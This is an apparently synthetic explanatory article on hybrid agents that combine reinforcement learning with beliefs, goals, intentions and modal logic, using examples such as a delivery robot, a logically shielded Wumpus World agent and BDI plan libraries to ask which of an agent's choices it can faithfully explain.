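# Combining reinforcement learning with beliefs, desires and modal logic so that agents can explain their choices

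## Reinforcement learning, mental states and modal logic: the background

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent may steer a robot, play a game or run a heating system. Training produces a table of numbers or the weights of a neural network, which are enough for choosing actions but are not the sort of reasons that one person gives another. Since the 1980s, a separate line of work in artificial intelligence has built agents from statements about what the agent believes, what it wants, which plan it has committed to and what it ought to do. Researchers often write these statements in a modal logic, which can express that a statement is true and also that an agent believes it, that it is always true or that it ought to be true.

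Hybrid designs keep the reinforcement learner and add beliefs, goals, plans or obligations around it or inside it, in the hope that the agent can then explain its choices. How well it can explain them depends on how much of each choice comes from the added structure, since some part usually still comes from a learned number.

### What the learner learns

At each step of a reinforcement learning (RL) problem, the agent is in a state, which describes its situation. It takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and a new state. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and the agent tries to find the policy with the largest total reward. Later rewards count for less, because a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. This is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which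 the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the basic methods. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a), the Q-value, of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

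Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions b available there. The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward plus the best it expects from the next state) and its previous one. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the agent adds to its previous estimate.

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take a short corridor past an open staircase or a detour. Its Q-values are 6.0 for the short corridor and 5.8 for the detour, so it takes the short corridor. Near the stairs it receives a reward of −4, and the best Q-value in the state it reaches is 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the new estimate for the short corridor is −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, the robot moves the old Q-value halfway towards this estimate, to 6.0 + 0.5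 × (5 − 6.0) = 5.5. The detour now has the higher Q-value, so the robot will take it on the next visit if it chooses by Q-value.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimated value would never learn more about the actions it had rated poorly, so during training it also tries some actions at random. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often, and a look-up table with one entry for each state-action pair. With other representations, the method may fail to converge correctly. This includes deep RL, which uses neural networks to estimate Q-values where a table would be far too large.

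### "Because its Q-value was highest"

If someone expected the robot to take the short corridor and asks why it took the detour, the correct answer is that the detour has a value of 5.8 and the corridor 5.5. This answer leaves out the stairs because the table stores only the sum that includes their −4. A reward of 0.5 followed by a state worth 5 would have produced the same 5.5. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) make this point with their own staircase example in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They accept that an answer in terms of expected reward is correct, but object that a user can hardly act on it. A user who learns that the stairs are the problem can block them off, but can do little with the fact that one number is larger than another.

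The researchers also ran a study with 81 people, who watched an agent cross a grid and tried to predict which way it would go next. One group saw the average Q-values of the two routes (in one example, 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down). A second group read sentences naming the dangerous objects a route would pass, a third saw a heatmap of the agent's values, and a fourth got no explanation. The researchers coded the participants' written comments and found that 48% of the Q-value group considered their explanations useful, compared with 81% of the group that read sentences. Only 28% of the Q-value group used the kind of information they were given when reasoning about the next move.

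The evidence on prediction is weaker. Of the people given sentences, 86% got both scored predictions right, compared with 67% of those given Q-values and 55% of those given neither. With about twenty people per group, the advantage of sentences over Q-values was not statistically significant. Q-values may therefore be of some help to an observer, but people struggled to find a use for them.

Better presentation would not fully solve the problem, because a Q-value also lacks information about what the agent expected to happen. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that, in general, this information cannot be recovered from the Q-value. In its counterexample, one action leads from a start state to an upper node and another leads to a lower node. At each node, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives a reward of 1, and there are no other rewards.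 Both opening actions therefore have a Q-value of 2, and the start state also has a value of 2. That value alone does not show which of the two routes the agent expects to follow.

The proof covers values alone, so someone with a simulator could still run the policy forward and watch where it goes. Yau and colleagues reply that a forward run may not match what the agent learned to expect if the environment is random, conditions in use differ from those in training, or the learning method has a systematic bias. They conclude that the material for this kind of explanation has to be collected while the agent learns. Beliefs, goals and plans are obvious candidates if a designer has to store something besides the values.

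### Intention as commitment

People have long, and naturally, explained actions by beliefs and desires. For example, she took an umbrella because she believed that it would rain and wanted to stay dry. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) argued that this kind of explanation leaves out intention, and that intention cannot be reduced to belief and desire. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a handbook chapter on belief, desire and intention (BDI), presents the theory and the logics that grew from it. Desires and intentions both incline a person to act, but a desire only potentially influences conduct, while an intention controls it. Intentions also have inertia, meaning that a person who has formed one does not reconsider it without some cause.

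In their first example, it is autumn and someone wants to go to Paris next spring, finds the idea feasible and forms the intention to go. The plan is very incomplete, with no date, means of transport or hotel. Over the following months the traveller fills it in, choosing a weekend, then the train over the plane, then the early train over the later one. Each decision raises the next question and rules out others. In a second example, a speaker who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow may sensibly look up trains, but has no reason to do so after deciding to drive.

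Under what Bratman calls a filter of admissibility, an agent rules out most options that clash with its existing intentions and beliefs before it weighs the rest. Some clashing options remain because adopting them would change the belief they clash with. The agent gives up an intention when it has achieved it, believes it cannot achieve it, or abandons a larger intention that this one served.

A rational agent would commit to a plan mainly because thinking takes time, and no agent can recompute the best course of action at every moment. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied this idea to artificial intelligence in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, which presents a design for an agent whose plans serve largely to limit how much more reasoning it has to do.

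The delivery robot, by contrast, looks up its values at the junction and takes the action with the larger one, then does the same one step later. Its path may be steady, but it carries nothing from one step to the next that would amount to having settled on the detour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future from the further intention with which someone acts, and both of these from simply doing something intentionally. One might charitably say that a Q-learner turns left with the intention of reaching its goal, but a plain table of Q-values has no place for an intention about the future, which is the kind that Bratman's theory is mostly about. The designer has to build in a commitment if the robot is to answer truthfully, "because I had already committed to the detour."

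### Truth in every world the agent considers possible

Building beliefs into a program, or proving anything about them, requires a more precise account of what a belief is. The standard account is possible-worlds semantics. In the simplest version, a possible world is a complete state of affairs, in which every basic statement is either true or false. An accessibility relation links each world to the worlds that are possible relative to it. In the general scheme given by Singh, Rao and Georgeff in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), a statement is necessary at a world if it is true at every world accessible from it, and possible if it is true at one or more of them. For belief, the accessible worlds are those compatible with everything the agent believes, so an agent believes p exactly when p is true at every world it considers possible.

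An example with three worlds is enough to show how this works. The robot is waiting on the ground floor. Let p be "the lift works" and q be "the corridor upstairs is clear". The robot has received a signal from the lift but cannot see upstairs.

| World | p: the lift works | q: the corridor is clear | Does the robot consider it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | yes |
| w2 | true | false | yes |
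| w3 | false | true | no |

The robot considers w1 and w2 possible, and p holds in both, so it believes p, which logicians write as B p. The corridor is clear in w1 and blocked in w2, so the robot believes neither q nor ¬q. Now suppose that the lift broke down a minute ago and the actual world is w3. The robot still considers only w1 and w2 possible, so it wrongly believes that the lift works. A logic of knowledge, by contrast, requires the actual world to be among the accessible ones, so whatever an agent knows is true.

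Conditions on the accessibility relation correspond to principles about belief. If at least one world is always accessible, an agent never believes both p and ¬p. Two further conditions, transitivity and Euclideanness, make the agent right about its own beliefs. If it believes p, it believes that it does, and if it does not believe p, it believes that it does not.

If p holds in every world that the robot considers possible, so does everything that follows logically from p. The robot therefore believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, however long the proof. No actual program does this, so practical agents keep a belief base, which is a finite store of statements.

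### Two logics of intention, and operators for time and duty

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized Bratman's theory in logic at about the same time as Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, but in a different way.

Cohen and Levesque build intention out of simpler parts. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, an agent has φ as an achievement goal if it prefers that φ be true eventually and believes that φ is false now. The goal is persistent (PGoal) if the agent will keep it until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true. An intention is then a persistent goal that the agent believes it will reach by some action of its own:

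Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F ∃α Happ(α) φ

where F means "eventually", and Happ(α) φ means that the agent performs action α and φ is true afterwards. Bratman's commitment sits in the word "until".

The definition correctly handles an important case: someone can intend to go to the dentist, and believe that going will cause pain, without intending the pain. But because the worlds an agent prefers must be among those it considers possible, the agent oddly "prefers" whatever it believes to be true, even when it is unwelcome. Meyer and colleagues add two reservations. The definition reduces intention to other attitudes, which Bratman had argued strongly against, and the logic does not represent how an agent gradually fills in a plan, from "Paris in spring" down to the early train.

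Rao and Georgeff take belief, goal and intention each as basic, with a separate accessibility relation for each, and then ask how the three should fit together. Their worlds are trees of possible futures instead of snapshots. One of their principles is that an agent has as a goal whatever option it intends:

INTEND(φ) → GOAL(φ)

for formulas φ that describe options open to the agent. Another says that in every possible future the agent eventually drops the intention, so it cannot put the matter off for ever; it may drop it because it has succeeded or because it has given up.

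The two systems seem to contradict each other, since belief implies preference in Cohen and Levesque's logic, while goals imply beliefs in Rao and Georgeff's. Meyer and colleagues trace this to different pictures of time. Cohen and Levesque treat history as a single line, and the agent is unsure which line it is on. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, time branches, and the branches are things the agent could do. Their principle then has a sensible meaning, which is that an agent believes it has the option of reaching its goals.

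Two other modal logics matter for hybrid agents. Temporal logic has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), so that a designer can require every request to lead to a delivery sooner or later:

G (request → F delivered)

Deontic logic has an operator Obl for what an agent ought to bring about, and its main axiom rules out a duty to bring about both a thing and its opposite:

Obl p → ¬Obl ¬p

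Permission is then the absence of a duty to the contrary. *Formal Methods in DAI* warns that this simple version runs into paradoxes.

The same chapter distinguishes two uses of logic. An agent may use a logic to store statements and reason with them, or only the designer may use it, to specify the agent and prove things about its behaviour. One language seldom serves both purposes, because an agent has to reason in real time, while a designer needs a language rich enough to describe everything the system might do. The distinction matters for explanation because a formula such as "The robot intends to deliver the parcel" can be true in the designer's analysis even when nothing in the robot's program corresponds to it, which leaves the robot with no intention to report.

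### The case for hybrids

Advocates of agents that store beliefs and goals promise that these agents can explain their choices. In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues say that such an agent has explicit reasons for choosing one thing over another and could explain them if necessary. For example, it might answer that the conditions for an action held and that it had earlier selected a plan containing that action. The user can then ask why it selected that plan. Koeman and colleagues also note that little research had gone into getting these agents to explain themselves in practice, although the agents can do so in principle.

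Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, observe that most BDI systems have plans fixed in advance, which leaves the agents unable to improve. A learner can adapt to situations that no programmer foresaw, but it gives no readable account of what it is doing. The argument for combining the two is that each supplies what the other lacks. Agiollo and Omicini also warn that developers impressed by the performance of learned models are starting to treat beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary. They consider this dangerous because engineers need these concepts to design agents correctly.

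This is a reasonable argument about engineering but a weaker one about explanation. Agiollo and Omicini list better decisions, more flexibility and more autonomy as the benefits of the combination. They present intelligibility as a merit that BDI agents already had, and it remains to be shown that the agents stay intelligible when a learner is added.

An agent's beliefs and goals may not fully explain its choices. In Gwendolen, the agent programming language that Koeman and colleagues work with, several plans may apply at once, and by default the agent takes the one the programmer wrote first. Its beliefs and goals explain why that plan was available, but the agent chose it over the other available plans because it came first in the file. Replacing the file order with a learned value may well give better choices, but the reason for choosing one available plan over another would then again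 be a number.

### What "a reason it can state" may mean

People disagree over what hybrids can deliver partly because they use the word "reason" for three different things. A bystander who sees the robot turn into the detour and asks why could want any of them.

Suppose a robot takes a detour instead of a short corridor. It could explain the choice in terms that people use by saying, "The other way goes past an open staircase, and I might fall." It could state what caused the choice: "The detour had a Q-value of 5.8 and the short corridor 5.5." If the values had been swapped, the robot would have taken the corridor. It could also justify the choice: "Robots must keep two metres away from open stairs." A justification shows that the choice was right by some rule or value, even if the rule played no part in producing the choice.

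A system can have any of these without the others. A Q-learner with a display can show the cause of its choice, but in terms that mean little to a bystander and don't justify the choice. Rationale generation, a technique that Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe, uses a model trained on human explanations to produce what a person might have said in the agent's situation after taking the same action. The result reads well but is not guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to name what produced the choice. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' own explanations fall between these two. They come from extra models, one for each source of reward, that learn alongside the policy. Combined, these models picked the same action as the agent 72% of the time. The robot may obey the rule about stairs to the letter even though the rule appears nowhere in the program. It keeps away because somebody wrote a −4 into the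 reward, perhaps with the rule in mind and perhaps to protect the paintwork.

The three can also coincide. Suppose the program checks the rule first and removes the short corridor from the options before it uses the learned values. "The rule forbids it" is then understandable, a justification, and the cause of the robot avoiding that corridor. If two permitted detours remain and the robot picks between them by Q-value, the rule still explains why it did not go past the stairs, but not why it chose one detour over the other.

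## Giving the learner explicit beliefs

In the detour example, a rule removed one option before the robot consulted its learned values. In *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) built an agent that also removes options first, based on its own beliefs. It stores its observations as logical statements, works out what follows from them, and rules out any move it cannot show to be safe. Q-learning then chooses among the remaining moves.

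They tested it on a simplified Wumpus World, a well-known puzzle in artificial intelligence. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach the top right corner. A few cells hold a wumpus, a monster that never moves and kills anyone who enters its cell. The agent cannot see the wumpuses, but it knows how many there are, and it notices a smell in any cell next to one. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put.

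This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The world has a definite state, but the agent observes only part of it. The agent can't learn about most of the grid from what it smells now, so it needs some record of the past. Many deep RL systems keep that record in a neural network's internal memory, which is hard for people to read, but this agent keeps it as a list of statements.

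### Stored statements and what follows from them

The list is the agent's belief base. An explicit belief is a statement in the base, and △p means that the agent explicitly believes p. After the agent smells nothing in its starting cell (column 1, row 1), its two explicit beliefs are that it is in cell 1,1 and that there is no smell there. An implicit belief, written □p, is a statement that the agent can deduce from its explicit beliefs and background knowledge. Here it can deduce that the cell above holds no wumpus, although that statement is not in the base.

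Emiliano Lorini, one of the five researchers, had worked out the underlying theory in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018). The usual possible-worlds account starts with an accessibility relation and reads the agent's beliefs off it. Lorini's account starts with the stored statements and computes the relation from them. A state σ lists everything that is true, including which statements the agent has stored. If K(σ) is the agent's belief base in σ, then:

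σ′ is accessible from σ exactly when K(σ′) = K(σ) and every statement in K(σ) is true in σ′

The belief base must be the same in both states, so the agent always knows what it has stored. It can still be wrong about the world, as the delivery robot was about the lift.

The agent's explicit beliefs stay a short list, while its implicit beliefs include every logical consequence of what it believes. The program deduces these consequences only when it needs an answer.

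The designer writes the background knowledge as a formula χ, which Engesser and colleagues call the common ground. In the wumpus problem, χ gives the number of wumpuses and links wumpuses to smells. The agent implicitly believes a statement if that statement is true in every accessible state that satisfies χ. A mistake in χ can therefore lead the agent to draw false conclusions from correct observations.

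### Answering a question about beliefs

Going through the states one by one would be hopeless. On a 7 by 7 grid, the model has 343 atomic statements about positions, wumpuses, smells and stored beliefs, and so 2³⁴³ combinations of true and false. The program instead checks whether one formula of ordinary propositional logic is valid, meaning true under every assignment of true and false:

(descr ∧ χ) → α

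where α is the statement in question. The formula descr describes the belief base: it contains every stored statement, the fact that the agent has stored it, and the fact that the agent has not stored any of the other statements that matter to the question.

Suppose that the agent has smelled nothing in cell 1,1 and the question is whether cell 1,2, just above, is free. Leaving out the parts of descr that make no difference here, the program checks:

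(pos₁,₁ ∧ ¬smell₁,₁ ∧ χ) → ¬wumpus₁,₂

This formula would be false only if there were a wumpus in cell 1,2 and everything on the left were true. But by the common ground, a wumpus in cell 1,2 makes cell 1,1 smell, and the agent has stored that cell 1,1 does not smell. The formula is therefore valid, so the agent implicitly believes that cell 1,2 is free and may go up.

If the agent had smelled something, the check would fail, because a wumpus above would fit everything the agent has stored. A wumpus to the right would fit as well, so the agent would have no belief about whether there is a wumpus above.

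The difficulty of such questions depends on whether one belief operator can appear inside another. For example, □₁□₂p means "agent 1 implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes p". To check it, a program has to consider every state that agent 1 thinks possible and, within each of them, every state that agent 2 thinks possible there. Each further operator adds another layer. With unlimited nesting, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory and unlimited time.

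Engesser and colleagues therefore do not allow one □ inside another. Each □ then needs only one validity check, and the checks don't depend on one another. They prove that the restricted problem is Θ₂-complete, so a program can solve it in polynomial time if it can send polynomially many independent queries to a solver for NP problems, such as propositional satisfiability. In practice, it sends the queries in parallel to a SAT solver, a standard tool that searches for an assignment that makes a formula true. The worst cases remain hard, even for one agent and simple statements.

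A lone agent loses nothing by the restriction. All the states it considers possible contain the same belief base, so it believes that it believes something exactly when it believes it. The restriction matters for agents that have to reason about each other, though they can still have beliefs about what another agent has explicitly stored.

### Q-learning on belief bases

Engesser and colleagues connect the logic to a learner by defining a belief-base POMDP, in which the agent's observation at each step is its whole belief base. Every action has formulas that determine what is true afterwards, both in the world and in the agent's beliefs. For example, going right changes the agent's position and its belief about its position, adds a belief about whether the new cell smells, and keeps all earlier beliefs about smells. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for meeting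 a wumpus.

The Q-table has a row for each belief base instead of each state of the world. After every episode, the program recalculates the values from all the transitions it has ever recorded:

Q_new(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q_old(s′, b) ] over all recorded uses of action a in belief base s

The average takes the place of a learning rate. The discount factor is 0.95, and during training the agent picks a random action 10% of the time.

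Q-learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the agent's past makes no further difference once its current state is known. Treating a belief base as the state can violate this assumption, because a list of statements may leave out relevant information. A full probability distribution over the hidden states satisfies the assumption. *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP Policies* (Laforest, Buffet and colleagues, 2025) describes such a distribution as a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions.

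In the wumpus problem, the belief base leaves out nothing relevant from the agent's history. The wumpuses stay put, the agent never deletes a smell report, and all permitted layouts are equally likely at the start, so the odds of each layout depend only on the belief base. If the wumpuses moved, "no smell in cell 2,3" would mean something different fifty steps after the agent stored it, but the new report and the old one would share a row of the table. Engesser and colleagues acknowledge that belief bases will not have the Markov property in general, and leave the cases where they lack it to future work.

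### The shield

Removing actions that break a logical condition before the learned policy chooses is called shielding. The condition for going up is:

χ_Up = ⋀ over all x, y ( △pos(x, y) → □¬wumpus(x, y+1) )

The agent can move up only if it can deduce that the cell above its stored position is free. The other moves have similar conditions. A designer could use the same mechanism to remove actions that a norm forbids.

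All these conditions are about the agent's beliefs, so the agent can check them against its own belief base. "Is the cell above free?" could not be a condition, because the agent cannot observe that cell.

If the starting cell has no smell, the agent may go up or right. If it has a smell, neither move is allowed, and since the agent learns nothing new by staying in the corner, it stays there until the episode ends after 100 steps. With two wumpuses on a 7 by 7 grid, 47 cells can hold one (the start and the goal are always free), which gives 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 layouts. In 91 of them, or 8.4%, a wumpus is next to the start. A wumpus is above the start in 46 of those 91 layouts and to the right of it in 46, so either move would kill the agent slightly more than half the time. With rewards of 1 and −1, staying put is better.

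But the shield would be just as strict if the risk were one in fifty, because a single possible layout with a wumpus in the cell above makes □¬wumpus false, however unlikely that layout is. The agent cannot represent a small risk, so it cannot choose to accept one to reach the goal, as an agent that worked with probabilities sensibly could.

Engesser and colleagues trained four versions of the agent on this grid, with ten runs of each: a plain learner, one with reward shaping, one with the shield, and one with both. The reward shaping gave the agent an extra 0.01 whenever it smelled a wumpus in a new cell, to encourage it to move around. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, so the agent met each layout about 28 times on average. The researchers tested every 200th policy on 100 separately drawn layouts.

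All four versions learned to reach the goal in most cases, but none could do so every time because in some layouts the wumpuses block every route or leave only dangerous ones. With the shield, the agent never ran into a wumpus, but it needed more steps to reach the goal. Reward shaping alone also raised the success rate and lowered the death rate, but by less than the shield did, and it changed the number of steps less. The shield alone gave the best overall result, measured as the success rate minus the death rate. Adding reward shaping to the shield slightly worsened that result and slightly shortened the paths.

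The absence of deaths is expected, because an agent that enters only cells it has proved to be free cannot meet a wumpus if the common ground is correct. It is more informative that such a cautious agent still outperformed the plain learner. An unshielded learner could find any policy that a shielded one can, so the advantage must lie in how much the agent learns in a limited number of episodes. The plain learner has to discover the danger separately for each belief base, largely by dying. The result comes from one small grid, and the measure does not include the longer paths.

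The shield also checks only one step ahead. This is enough in the Wumpus World, where staying put is always safe, but in a building with one-way doors a series of safe steps could lead into a trap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) deals with conditions on the whole journey, which require the agent to reach a goal and avoid bad states on the way. Its shield tracks the belief support, the set of states that the agent's observations have not ruled out. Updating this set requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The paper proves that the support alone determines whether the agent can meet the condition. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also uses belief supports.

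A belief support serves much the same purpose as the accessible states in the wumpus agent, and it allows stronger guarantees. It is less convenient for explanation because it lists the states that remain possible but not the observations that ruled out the others. The belief base keeps such observations, for example "no smell in cell 1,1", which the agent could tell a person.

### What this agent could explain

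Engesser and colleagues do not generate any explanations, but the wumpus agent contains information that could explain some of its choices. The French project that helped fund their work started in February 2023 and runs for 48 months. In *Epistemic Reinforcement Learning*, the project's coordinator, Baelde, expected the decisions of its learning algorithms to be explainable.

Suppose someone asks the agent why it did not go up. If the shield removed that move, the SAT solver has found a counterexample, a layout that fits everything the agent knows and has a wumpus in the cell above. The agent could answer, "I can smell a wumpus here, and it may be in the cell above." If asked how it knew that a move was safe, it could cite the stored statement that the deduction used, "There was no smell." Both answers would be faithful because the shield used these statements to remove or allow the move.

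If asked "Why did you go up and not right?" about its first move, the agent can only answer that up had the larger Q-value. There is no smell at the start, so the shield allows both moves. They are equally good because the grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, and any difference between their Q-values is an accident of training. A fluent answer about wumpuses would be made up.

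Later in the journey, the difference between two Q-values may reflect a real advantage, such as a shorter route or a lower risk of a dead end. As with the delivery robot and the stairs, the table does not show which. The readable label on each row does help, because the agent can report exactly what it believed when it chose. But those beliefs are the same for both moves, so they cannot explain why it preferred one.

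The shield even takes some information away. The agent never tries a move that the shield removes, so the Q-value for that move stays at its initial value of 0. If someone asks how much worse it would have been to go up, the shielded agent has no estimate. A plain learner usually has one, but it sometimes dies while learning it.

### Knowledge that someone has to write

A person has to write the vocabulary, the common ground, the effects of each action and the shield. Engesser and colleagues present this as a strength, because experts can add what they know directly. But it is easy to leave something out, and the common ground printed in their paper is missing a rule. It lists the rule that every cell next to a wumpus smells and the rule that a cell without a smell is not next to a wumpus, which are logically equivalent. Neither implies that a smell must come from a wumpus in a neighbouring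 cell. An agent with only these rules could work out that some cells have no wumpus, but it could never use a smell to locate one, although their description of the game says it can. The missing rule may well be in their code.

Contradictory beliefs are more dangerous than missing ones. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a smell in a cell and, on a later visit, reports none. The agent keeps its old beliefs, so its belief base now contains both statements. No state makes both true, so no state is accessible, and every statement is vacuously true in all accessible states. The agent now implicitly believes that every cell is free, and the shield allows every move just when the agent has most reason to be careful. Engesser and colleagues leave it to the modeller to prevent inconsistent beliefs. A practical system should probably check for contradictions at every step and stop if it finds one.

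Axioms written by experts can also be weaker than they look. Sulc and Hellert (2025), in *Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics*, built a system that diagnoses faults in a simulated particle accelerator. It involves no reinforcement learning. A language model suggests causes, and the system checks them against axioms in modal logic before it updates a set of possible worlds. One axiom is that whenever there is a report of a fault in the klystron (a power amplifier), there is also a report of a fault in the radio-frequency power:

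□(klystron_fault_reported → rf_power_fault_reported)

Sulc and Hellert argue that this would rule out a diagnosis that reverses cause and effect. But the implication is true whenever both reports are present, whichever fault caused the other, so it rules out neither diagnosis. The system got all three test cases right, but in the one that involved this axiom, the language model had already suggested the correct cause, so that case did not test the axiom.

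Two other limits of the wumpus agent look easier to overcome. Its actions are deterministic, so each move has exactly one result in a given state of the world. On a slippery floor, the shield would have to check every cell the agent might slide into. The agent's table of learned values also cannot generalise, so what it learns about a smell in one corner does not help it in another. Engesser and colleagues plan to replace the table with a neural network. The shield would stay as readable as it is now, since it does not use the learned values, but the agent's preferences among allowed moves would become harder to inspect.

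Agents built on language models can write their own belief statements without a fixed vocabulary, but they may not act on these beliefs, as the title of *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) suggests.

### Beliefs as probabilities, desires as preferences

Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neurobiology, offers a different way to put beliefs into an agent. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Inference* that the theory meets a classical standard for explaining actions, which is to name the beliefs and desires that caused them. The agent's beliefs are probabilities over the hidden states of the world. Its desires are also probabilities, with higher ones assigned to the observations it wants more, and there is no separate reward function.

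The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. In a simple case, this is the same as choosing the action with the highest value of:

expected log-preference for what it will observe + expected information about the hidden state

Wilson and colleagues use a T-shaped maze in which one arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. Entering an arm traps the agent there, but the agent can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is.

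An example with invented numbers shows how the agent chooses. Suppose its preferences are 0.5 for cheese, 0.1 for a shock and 0.2 for each of the two signs it might see at the cue. With logarithms to base 2, entering an arm scores the average of log 0.5 and log 0.1, which is −2.16, and brings no useful information. Visiting the cue scores log 0.2, or −2.32, plus one bit of information about where the cheese is, for a total of −1.32. The agent visits the cue because of this information, since an arm would score slightly higher on preferences alone.

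This agent can explain why it prefers one available action to another, whereas the wumpus agent leaves that preference to its Q-table. The explanation "I did not know which arm had the cheese, and the cue would tell me" gives the belief and the part of the score that decided the choice. The agent can also represent small risks, which a logical shield cannot.

The demonstration involves very little learning. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs about the maze by hand to match the truth, and also gave it its liking for cheese and dislike of shocks. They then measured empowerment, which is how much control the agent has over what it will observe next. Empowerment was 1 bit at the start, 0 in a trap and about 1.58 bits after a visit to the cue. These figures don't measure whether people understand the agent's choices. The case for explainability is that an observer can inspect each part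 of the model, which is easy in a maze with three actions. In a large model with learned probabilities, the parts would still be labelled, but an observer would also have to find out where the probabilities came from.

### Beliefs that select the action

*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) combines learning with a temporal logic of knowledge in a network of agents. The agents learn by trial and error in a bandit problem, where each agent repeatedly picks one of 16 actions with uncertain rewards, and its choice does not affect what it faces next. Using the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, each agent tracks the average reward for every action, adds a bonus for those it has tried less, and picks the action with the highest total. This is reinforcement learning only in a broad sense, as the agents do not learn a policy that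 maps states to actions and have no sequences of actions to plan.

The agents use the logic when conditions change. Each possible world specifies the average reward of each of the 16 actions. If too many of an agent's recent predictions are wrong, it gathers evidence about which world it is now in, chooses one and tells the other agents. It then resets its reward estimates to match that world, so the best action there immediately has the highest estimate.

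A ring of ten agents took 160 steps to recover from a change when the agents shared both beliefs and reward statistics, and 600 when they shared only the statistics. When they shared only news of changed beliefs, they took 400 steps and sent 20 messages, compared with 50,000 messages when they shared statistics. In larger rings, where news takes longer to travel, this method lost its speed advantage. With 300 agents, its basic version took 950 steps, compared with 650 for sharing statistics.

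Here a belief helps the agent select an action as well as rule others out. An agent could explain, "I switched to action 7 because I now think we are in world 3, where action 7 has the highest reward," and this would be nearly the whole cause of the switch. This is possible because Alshammari and Bennis list the candidate worlds and their rewards in advance, so identifying the world almost settles the choice. In the wumpus problem, an agent that knew where every wumpus was would still have to find a good route.

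The explanation would also be only as accurate as the belief. In one set of tests, the fully cooperative agents sometimes detected a change that had not happened, and their reward fell by 10 to 25% for 40 to 50 steps. An agent that explained its behaviour during those steps would correctly report why it acted, but its belief about the world would be wrong.

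## Giving the learner goals and plans

The wumpus agent can report its beliefs, but it has no goal to report. The far corner matters only because the agent receives a reward of 1 there. BDI agents also store goals and plans for reaching them, so they can explain an action by saying, "I was delivering a parcel, and this is how I deliver parcels."

Most BDI agents cannot learn, and researchers have been trying to change that for about twenty years. Whether the agent can still explain its choices depends on which part of its reasoning the learner takes over.

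### The BDI cycle

A BDI agent repeats the same loop for as long as it runs. Bosello (2020), in *Integrating BDI and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the loop in pseudo-code. Slightly simplified, with B for beliefs, D for desires and I for intentions, it begins:

```
percept ← sense the environment
B ← revise(B, percept)
D ← options(B, I)
I ← filter(B, D, I)
plan ← choose(B, I)
```

The agent then carries out the plan one action at a time. After each action, it senses again, revises its beliefs, and checks whether to reconsider its intentions and whether the plan still makes sense.

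Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel for the second floor and a half-empty battery. It senses a signal from the lift and adds "the lift works" to its beliefs. It then generates two options, delivering the parcel and recharging. These may conflict, because an agent's desires, unlike its intentions, need not be consistent. The robot therefore applies a filter much like Bratman's, commits to the delivery, chooses a plan and sets off.

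Airiau, in *BDI programming*, a set of course slides, writes a plan as e : ψ ← P. Here e is the event that triggers the plan, ψ (psi) is the context (the condition under which the agent may use it) and P is the body, which lists the steps. A robot that can climb stairs might have two plans for the same goal:

```
deliver : lift_works  ← call the lift; ride up; drive to the room
deliver : stairs_open ← climb the stairs; drive to the room
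```

The agent usually just selects a plan from such a library. Bosello explains that developers work out the plans beforehand because planning from scratch takes a lot of computation.

### Where learning has entered the cycle

In October 2025, Agiollo and Omicini sorted 98 papers by which part of a BDI agent uses machine learning. A paper can appear in more than one row.

| Step | What the delivery robot does | Papers using machine learning here |
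|---|---|---|
| Sense | reads the lift's signal | 8 |
| Revise beliefs | replaces "the lift works" when it breaks down | 7 |
| Generate options | considers delivering and recharging | 0 |
| Filter | commits to delivering | 3 |
| Choose or make a plan | takes the lift or the stairs | 62 |
| Act | drives, and checks whether it has arrived | 5 |

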